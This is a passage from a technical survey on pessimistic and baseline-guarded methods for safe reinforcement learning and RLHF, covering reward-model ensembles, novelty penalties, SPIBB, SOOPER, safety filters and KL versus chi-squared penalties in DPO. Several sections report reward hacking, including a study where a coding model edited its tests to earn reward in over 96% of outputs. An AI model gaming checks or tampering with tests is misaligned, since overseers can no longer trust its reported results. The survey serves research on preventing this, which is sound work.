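In 221 of 1,000 simulations of small random problems with linear models, the uncertainty penalty became a bonus somewhere. The versions with shared targets failed completely in AntMaze. Their code differed from MSG's by only two lines, so an engineer could easily write a program that looks pessimistic but isn't.

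MSG sometimes also needed a CQL-style penalty, particularly when the data came only from experts. Without examples of bad actions, the networks may not disagree about them. Training with 64 networks was about six times slower than with four, even though the networks were small. Ensembles that share weights to reduce computation were very unreliable in AntMaze, so the evidence for large, independent ensembles does not carry over to the small or partly shared ensembles that are practical for language models.

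### Best-of-N sampling and reward hacking

A reward model for a language model also learns from a fixed dataset of human judgements of past responses. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use it. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

A larger N gives more chances of a good response, but also more chances of a bad one that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one response in 200 is bad in this way and that the reward model always scores it highest. The chance that the candidates include such a response is 4% with N = 8 and 92% with N = 512. As with the lucky routes, choosing the maximum of many estimates favours those with large errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by exploiting mistakes in the reward.

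*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When the reward model chose the answer, accuracy peaked at 79.3% as N increased, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution of responses further than best-of-N can. Best-of-N shifts it by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for N = 512. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that training against a reward model produced much larger divergences than best-of-N, and more visible hacking.

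### One formula for many reward models

The obvious pessimistic remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score where they disagree. Developers have combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of these rules from one expression, the effective reward

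−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over the reward models' scores r.

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who chooses the reward models' weights to minimise the weighted average score plus β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The best choice makes each model's weight proportional to exp(−r/β), where r is its score, so the models with the lowest scores get the most weight. Substituting these weights gives the formula. If β is very large, the weights barely change and the result is essentially the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the scores have a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Reversing both minus signs in the formula gives the optimistic version.

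Suppose β = 1 and three reward models score one response 6, 3 and 3 because the first model has an error that the others don't share. They score another response 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9, but all three make the same error, and a careful reader would give it 1.

| Rule | Scores 6, 3, 3 | Scores 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Effective reward, β = 1 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.5 | 5.0 |
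| Minimum | 3.0 | 4.9 |

For the first response, the adversary cuts the weight of the score of 6 from a third to about 2%, which removes most of the quirk's influence. For the second, the scores nearly agree, so reweighting them changes little and the bad response wins under every rule. No choice of β would change this, because the effective reward always lies between the lowest score and the mean.

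The variance rule can also fall below every score in the ensemble, as it does for the first response here. Hahami and colleagues recommend it for small ensembles because other features of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. They also suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty, but stress that the two play different roles. With a weight of 0.05, the variance rule would give the first response −26, while the exact formula would give 3.02. Both versions therefore need some care with a small ensemble.

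The derivation assumes that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they might be. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training undermines this assumption because it records narrow and overwhelming preferences in the same way. They suggest using raters' stated confidence instead.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often reward models make different mistakes. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed on responses chosen by best-of-N, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response from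 16 candidates more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models helped, and more varied ensembles helped more. Eisenstein and colleagues compared best-of-N summaries of Reddit posts with the language model's ordinary output, using a larger reward model as the judge. The best-of-N summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These figures come from averaging the members' scores, which was usually the best way to combine them or close to it. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other methods.

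Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. A single model was right 82.9% of the time, and the mean of five 84.8%. Subtracting a multiple of the variance reduced this to 84.0%, and taking the minimum reduced it to 82.4%, worse than a single model. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, so it does not show which rule works best when optimization pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors.

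Training against the ensembles exposed mistakes that all the members shared. About 8% of the human-rated answers from a helpful assistant contained lists, compared with roughly half of the answers after training. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. In each case, all the ensemble's members gave the changed outputs higher scores.

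They suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data the members extrapolate in the same way. Sun and colleagues offer some support for this. The members of their ensemble disagreed about as much on unfamiliar material, including legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese, as they did on ordinary chat.

Their own reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each response. It was more uncertain about the unfamiliar material, and a language model trained with it kept improving for longer. But it measures uncertainty by how much a response's predicted range of rewards overlaps with those of other responses. If all the spreads equal 1 and the other means are 0, a response with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, while one with a mean of 5 has an overlap of only 0.04. An exploit with an unusually high score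 would therefore receive a smaller penalty, unless its predicted spread also grew.

### Caution penalises unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues look for unfamiliarity directly instead of relying on disagreement. Their method, caution, adapts random network distillation, which gives exploring agents a bonus where a trained network fails to imitate a fixed one. Caution uses this imitation error as a penalty instead.

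The fixed network consists of the first few layers of the reward model. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the output of those layers, using ordinary responses that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. For a new response y to a prompt x, the score is

r̂(x, y) − λ · (prediction error)²,

where r̂ is the reward model's score. The second network needs prompts but no human ratings, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward model itself.

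They trained this penalty only on GSM8K, then also applied it to two harder datasets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| How the program chooses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
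| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. The gain depends heavily on which features the penalty uses. In a separate comparison at the same N, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and at most 74.9% with random features. Full-size predictors had about half the error of lightweight ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy, because they also learned to reproduce unfamiliar responses.

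That last result shows that caution is far from a lower confidence bound. The penalty in a lower confidence bound needs to exceed the error in the estimated reward, but caution's penalty measures how unusual a response looks, without using human ratings. Yu and colleagues scale it to average zero on ordinary responses, so a very typical response gets a bonus. They prove that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √log N, but only in a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions.

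### Why the novelty penalty can win alone

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the program did best when it ignored the reward model altogether and returned the most typical response. Yu and colleagues argue that on problems much harder than those in its training data, the reward model's scores mostly reflect superficial preferences. Giving those scores any weight then brings back some of the errors the penalty was supposed to prevent.

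Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone produced 8.8 of the 9.6 points of improvement. This resembles the survival instinct, in which the data led to good behaviour without a useful reward. It also resembles copying an expert's most frequent action, which works well if the usual response is mostly right.

Formatting may account for part of the gain. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer in the wrong format that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved down to 996th. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below what guessing should achieve. This suggests that many of the responses the reward model chose did not give an answer in a form the checker accepted. Avoiding those responses is useful, but it is not the same as recognising good reasoning.

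Penalizing unfamiliar outputs is a poor substitute for knowing the reward when the goal is safety. If a language model often gives the same dangerous advice, that advice is typical and receives little penalty, while an unusual but careful warning may receive a large one.

A valid confidence bound would not have helped the reward model on BigBench-Hard either. If the reward model is equally unreliable on every candidate, the bound subtracts the same amount from each score and the ranking stays the same. The theory guarantees a good choice only when the data cover at least one good option. Otherwise, the learner needs a fallback, such as a policy that people already trust.

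## Does a known safe policy still protect the learner?

A trusted baseline policy can protect a neural network much as it protects a tabular algorithm, and in experiments it often does. But the agent must switch to the baseline in time, and the baseline must be safe in the states where it takes over. Theorists use baselines in three ways, each of which requires different knowledge.

| Role of the baseline | When the agent follows it | What the agent must know |
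|---|---|---|
| Performance floor | When it has too little reward in hand to risk a bad trial | The baseline's average reward |
| Default | Wherever it has few records | The baseline's action probabilities and the visit counts |
| Fallback | When the predicted cost reaches the budget | What would happen if the baseline took over |

### A floor on performance

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new web pages but must never fall more than 10% behind the revenue its usual page would have earned. In general, the total expected reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is the largest fraction of that reward the company is willing to lose.

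Suppose the delivery robot's long route earns 6 per trip and α = 0.1. The floor rises by 5.4 per trip, so each trip on the long route adds 0.6 to the robot's margin above the floor. An unknown route might earn nothing and reduce the margin by 5.4, so the robot can try one after nine trips on the long route. Conservative UCB selects the action with the highest upper confidence bound, but plays the default if a pessimistic estimate of the margin would otherwise fall below zero.

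Wu and colleagues show that this caution adds a fixed penalty to the regret bound. A simpler algorithm that builds up all its savings before exploring multiplies the bound by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 for μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A company usually knows μ₀ well from past data. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which covers the linear setting, also assumes a known μ₀ at first, then extends the method to an unknown μ₀.

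The problem is harder when actions change the state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that an action can look harmless for one step and still lead to a state where even the baseline performs badly. Returning to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the margin above the floor. The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, runs an optimistic policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total reward stays above the floor. The proof assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent mistakes, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

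A floor on the running total also allows very bad episodes if the agent has earned enough surplus reward beforehand. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore applies the floor to the expected reward of every episode, so earlier surplus can't make up for a bad one. Both versions limit only lost reward. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts this with a CMDP, where the constraint may concern something unrelated to reward, such as collisions.

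### A default where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that learns a new policy from a fixed set of records. If an action has fewer than N∧ records in a state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action with at least N∧ records has the highest estimated value in that state.

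Suppose the baseline takes the corridor 70% of the time, the long route 20% and the lift 10%, and there are only three records of the lift being used. The new policy still takes the lift 10% of the time and uses the better of the other two routes for the remaining 90%.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · log(2SA·2^S/δ)),

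minus the improvement that the data predict. Here V is the largest possible total reward and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, V = 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 5% and N∧ = 10, the bound on the loss relative to the baseline is 181, but the baseline earned only 0.4, so the loss could not exceed 0.4. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action that the policy may change. The experiments used values of N∧ between about 5 and 20.

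Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, explain that the theoretical threshold is often too large for practice, so developers tune it instead. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments. Wienhöft and colleagues also tighten the bound without changing the algorithm, by replacing each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-way choices in the proof. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

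SPIBB worked well even with thresholds that gave no safety guarantee. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on value estimates based on one or two records of an action. SPIBB almost always avoided this. One variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant has no safety theorem but was safer in most of the tests. It lost this advantage when a random policy had collected the data.

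For neural networks, "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) replaces an action's visit count with a pseudo-count based on distance. Each record of that action counts for 1 minus its distance from the current state, or zero if the distance is more than 1. Records at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 therefore give a pseudo-count of 1.3. On a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB beat the baseline on average, and with pseudo-count thresholds of 8 or more it also beat the baseline on the worst 10% of runs.

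Distance is meaningful for the helicopter's position and velocity, but much less so for images or text. The rule of copying the baseline is still easy to apply to problems with image or text inputs, but the count that triggers it is hard to transfer.

### SOOPER hands over during an episode

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues introduce SOOPER, a close deep reinforcement learning counterpart of OptPess-LP. Both combine optimism about reward, pessimism about cost and a baseline policy, but SOOPER decides at every step whether the baseline should act.

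1. **Learn a model.** An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its spread σ serves as the measure of uncertainty.
2. **Estimate the baseline's cost pessimistically.** For each state and action, SOOPER estimates the total cost of taking that action and following the baseline afterwards. It adds λσ to the cost of every step.
3. **Test each action.** If the cost so far plus this pessimistic estimate is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline acts.
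4. **Train in simulation.** The agent practises inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the test would call the baseline. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would still have earned. A bonus proportional to σ encourages the agent to explore.

Suppose the robot's budget is 0.2 collisions. The model predicts 0.05 collisions if the robot enters the corridor and then follows the baseline, and the uncertainty penalty adds 0.25. The total of 0.30 is over the budget, so the baseline takes over. After more data reduce the penalty to 0.10, the total is 0.15 and the robot may enter. If it hits something, its collision count exceeds 0.2 and the baseline finishes the trip.

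In theory, the pessimistic estimate should use the worst model consistent with the data. Searching for that model is intractable, so SOOPER uses the penalty λσ instead. If λ is large enough, the resulting estimate is provably at least as pessimistic as the one from the worst model.

Ending simulated episodes at handover turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so standard deep reinforcement learning can train the agent. Suppose the robot has earned 2 when the test fails, and the baseline would earn another 3 from there. The episode is worth 5, less than the 6 the robot would earn by following the baseline from the start. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers that waste reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings on two tasks, the agent received no signal that it had triggered the baseline and continued to incur high costs.

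ActSafe, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, first explores to improve its model without regard to reward. Its reward guarantee covers only the final policy, so it may perform poorly while learning. SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time, which allows a bound on regret over the whole run.

### What SOOPER's theorem requires

Under its assumptions, SOOPER meets the constraint in every episode with high probability. Its regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, this bound is below N only if Γ is less than 3.7. Γ is about 5 for a linear model with a single feature, so the bound is informative only for very long runs.

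The safety guarantee matters more here, and the neural version does not establish the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Status in the neural version |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise is added to each next state | Not always true, but SOOPER also stayed within budget with uniform noise in the actions |
| Dynamics, rewards and costs have known Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast they change | False for some benchmark costs, which jump from 0 to 1 at a collision |
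| The dynamics belong to a known kernel class and have a known limit on their complexity | Unverified, since neural networks replace the kernel model |
| The true dynamics stay within a known multiple of σ from the prediction | Unproven, since σ is the spread of an ensemble |
| The baseline is safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and its cost is limited from every state | A goal of the baseline's training, checked only by experiment |

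The theorem also specifies λ. With costs of at most 1, a kernel bounded by 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, λ would be 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of a step. In the neural version, developers can tune λ. Wendl and colleagues found that larger values made constraint satisfaction more robust on a pole-balancing task but lowered rewards.

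### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued learning with the correct ones. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, which included walking robots and navigation among obstacles. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed safe. It also worked from 64-by-64-pixel images, by learning its model on features from a pretrained image network.

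The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER started from a baseline that came from a simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the baseline's reward and stayed within the budget. In another test, it started from a baseline trained on about ten minutes of real driving data, and again improved on the baseline while meeting the constraint.

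A good baseline also speeds up learning. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method whose fallback was to brake. Both methods were safe and started training from the same policy, but braking led to slower learning.

These results are encouraging for a deep method, though they concern only average cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on individual states for future work. The experiments also relied on resetting the system after each episode.

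### Safety filters

A safety filter checks the actions the agent proposes and changes any that are unsafe. Filters built from a simplified model with finitely many states are usually called shields. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacing an unsafe action with a known safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three methods kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further.

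*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a perfect filter does not limit what an agent can achieve without failing, although designers often worry that filters will. A perfect filter is defined using the largest set of states in which the agent can avoid failure forever. It changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of this set. If a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

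This is because any policy that never leaves the set passes through the filter unchanged, so the filter removes no safe option. The agent also gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions, because the filter replaces them. A stricter filter would remove some safe options. For example, if the robot could earn 7 by driving slowly through the corridor without collisions, a filter that allowed only the long route would limit it to 6.

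The theorem requires a perfect filter, a start inside the safe set, and dynamics that do not change over time. Krasowski and colleagues add that the filter's model must cover every safety-relevant behavior the real system might show, and that provably safe methods do not apply without such a model. According to Oh and colleagues, standard numerical methods can compute the safe set for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. Their benchmark gives the agent more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy.

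Two filters were tested on a simulated car. One relied on the network's prediction of whether a state was safe, and it reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. It had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and the final reward was at least as high as without a filter. This check works because a stationary car is known to be safe and the simulator predicts the car's motion accurately.

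The theorem covers the end of training but not how long training takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues study one cause of slow learning. If the safe limit is 1 metre per second, projection changes proposed speeds of 2 and 5 to 1. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 2 is closer to the limit. This loss of information does more damage when the projection is part of the policy network than when it is part of the environment, although the best achievable reward is the same under mild assumptions. Penalising the distance between the proposed and corrected actions helps in both cases.

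### A baseline that fails on unfamiliar states

A fallback policy that is reliable in the situations it was trained on may still fail in those where a learner uses it. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeExplorer* with simulated robots that switch to a recovery policy whenever they leave a region around their normal upright posture. When run from states that a trained learner had reached, the recovery policy succeeded 97 to 100% of the time on the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Go1, but only 70 to 91% on the Ant, another four-legged robot.

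During training, 8.7% of recoveries on the Ant ended in a fall. If failures are independent, ten handovers have a 60% chance of causing at least one fall. A learner that relies on such a fallback without learning to avoid danger can fall more often than one with no fallback at all:

| Method on the Ant | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 37,600 | 259 |
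| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 51,987 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, adapted to PPO | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO, no recovery policy | 838 | 1,153 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 | 2,698 |

In this comparison, two earlier methods, Recovery RL and Safe Legged, used the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer. They train the agent on data that include the recovery policy's actions, as if the agent had chosen them. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the main policy update and separately trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded. Versions without this condition reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten.

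On another walking robot, using SafeExplorer with recovery policies that were too weak led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training. Training the recovery policy may also involve falls. When the researchers counted all of these falls, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrank from a factor of 43 to 2 on the Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1.

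SOOPER's assumptions rule out this failure, but it may still occur in the neural version. If the networks in the ensemble all underestimate the cost of driving fast through a crowd, as in the earlier example, SOOPER could let the robot do so. The baseline would take over only once the robot was in the crowd, where the baseline might never have been tested.

### States with no safe way back

In some states, every available action leads to harm. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it first sees a staircase 1.5 metres ahead, no policy, including the baseline, can prevent the fall. To stop in time, the robot would have had to slow to about 1.7 metres per second before the staircase came into view.

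A perfect filter would have slowed the robot down, because its safe set excludes fast approaches to places where there might be stairs. But someone must supply that knowledge before training. SOOPER also looks ahead by estimating what would happen if the baseline took over after the next action. That helps only if its model predicts the danger or is uncertain enough about it. The agent cannot safely collect examples of dangerous states, so the model may have to learn about them from a simulator or past accidents.

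Other theories remove the difficulty by assumption. The proof for CUCRL2 assumes that the agent can recover from anything. According to Wendl and colleagues, a method called MASE relies on an emergency stop that works in every state, an assumption they consider restrictive. Such a stop is realistic for a slow delivery robot on a level floor, but not for an aircraft in flight.

Sometimes no controller can guarantee safety, because a person could always run into the robot. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers then often weaken the requirement, so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations. Designers can then prove that the controller meets the weaker requirement, but this no longer guarantees that nobody will get hurt.

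## Does staying close to the original model keep a language model safe?

Developers of language models seldom have a baseline policy that they know to be safe. Many instead penalise the new policy for departing from the reference policy. This penalty limits how much the model changes on average, but it does not limit harm. The reference policy may already produce harmful responses, and the new policy can stay close to it on average while making a rare harmful response thousands of times more likely.

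### What the penalty does

Training with a KL penalty maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Lambert explains that developers traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. With β = 0.05, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4.

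The KL penalty resembles SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever it has few records. But SPIBB lets the policy change freely where the data are good, while the KL penalty applies equally whether or not the data support a change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the true reward depended only on the distance from the initial model, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

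### A reference policy with bad habits

Under the formula above, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. This is a problem if a bad response gets the same reward as a good one. Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, tampers with the tests 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The checker accepts both the honest solutions and the tampering. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. The model then solves the problem honestly 83% of the time and tampers 17% of the time.

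Tampering makes up one in six accepted responses both before and after training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) states more generally that this share stays the same for every β if the policy can change its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, which can raise or lower the share. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that limiting the KL divergence guarantees a small chance of hacking only if the reference policy's chance is also small.

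*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on a model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each solution with an unchanged test file, but it could also earn the reward by editing the tests. The reference policy had learned from demonstrations, 10% of which cheated this way. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, whether β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

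The KL penalty may have failed because it was too small. If the reference policy cheated one time in ten, as the demonstrations did, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the tests is 1. Damani and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty failed because it applies to single tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole response. But the divergence for a whole response is exactly the sum of the expected divergences for its tokens, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.

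A second model that classified whole responses worked much better. Damani and colleagues trained it to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's responses, and multiplied the reward by its estimated probability that the response was a demonstration. Cheating fell to 1%. The method relied on most demonstrations being honest, so that frequent cheating distinguished the policy's responses from them.

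### One response in a million

A reference policy that almost never causes harm is not enough to keep a model safe either. Suppose it gives a certain harmful response with probability one in a million, and training raises this to 10%. That response adds 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.000001), or about 1.15, to the KL divergence. The other responses become slightly less likely, which brings the total down to 1.06. Even a policy that always gives the harmful response has a divergence of only 13.8.

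The chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to this change. It is defined as

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y),

and moving 10% of the probability onto the harmful response raises it from 0 to about 10,000. This is the same expression as the gap in CQL's value estimates. Like the coverage number, it grows with the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, not with the logarithm of that ratio.

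A very small KL divergence gives some protection. *RL Forgets!* uses a standard inequality showing that no group of responses can gain more than √(KL/2) in total probability. Guaranteeing a gain of at most one percentage point requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002, which leaves little room for learning. Even then, a one-in-a-million response could become about 60 times as likely.

A penalty is even weaker than a fixed limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful response 0.7 higher than every other response. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives that response 55% of the time.

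### A one-line change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead. They prove that this divergence bounds how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference policy's. Roughly, the average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy.

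Suppose the reward model in the example overrates the harmful response by 1 and scores every other response correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.001, so it looks excellent in testing. Under the new policy, which gives the harmful response 10% of the time, its average error is 0.1. The bound is also 0.1, because it multiplies 0.001 by √10,001, which is about 100. Nobody could tell from the KL divergence of 1.06 that the error had grown a hundredfold.

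Their algorithm, χPO, changes how DPO turns probabilities into an implicit reward. If z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO uses β · log z and χPO uses

β · (z + log z).

The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation of DPO then no longer holds. χPO also clips very large differences between implicit rewards.

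With β = 0.05, making a response 100,000 times as likely implies an extra reward of about 0.58 under DPO, but about 5,000 under χPO. A moderate error in the reward therefore can't cause such a large change under χPO. Its mixed penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of only about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty. The harmful response that the reward model overrated by 0.7 would rise to about 12 in a million instead of 55%. Developers could also directly limit the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one, using calibration to set the limit.

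Huang and colleagues use an example to show how this matters when data are limited. Their reference policy gives a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two other responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. A fourth response, with a reward of 0, has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither of the two rare responses appears in the data, and the learner may then confuse them.

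Suppose n = 1,000 and the learner has confused the two rare responses. With β = 0.032, DPO gives the worthless one 99.99% of the time, while χPO gives it about 0.8% of the time and the decent response almost always. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the decent one, a problem researchers have observed in real models. A larger β would help DPO here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate problem in which no choice of β works.

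### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy π*. With high probability, the reward it loses relative to π* is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here V is an upper bound on the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the accepted probability of error. C(π*), another coverage number, is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*, and it equals 1 + χ².

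As with the lower-confidence-bound rule, the data need to cover only the policy that the learner is meant to match, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. DPO's guarantees depend instead on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

Unlike most of the theory, the guarantee applies to neural networks in principle. It assumes that the network can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, that β is chosen to suit the coverage of π*, and that raters' choices follow the standard preference model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy coverage guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

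A model with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. With R = 1, V = 2 and C(π*) = 2, the bound falls below 1 only after about 5 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. A sharper way of counting policies might greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. The theorem also concerns only reward, so it protects against harm only to the extent that the raters' preferences account for that harm.

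The experiment used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

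In the first row, which is the usual set-up for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO tolerates long training and a small β, which ruin DPO. However, χPO's extra term makes its penalty stronger at the same β. The results show that χPO is easier to tune safely, but not that its best model is better than DPO's.

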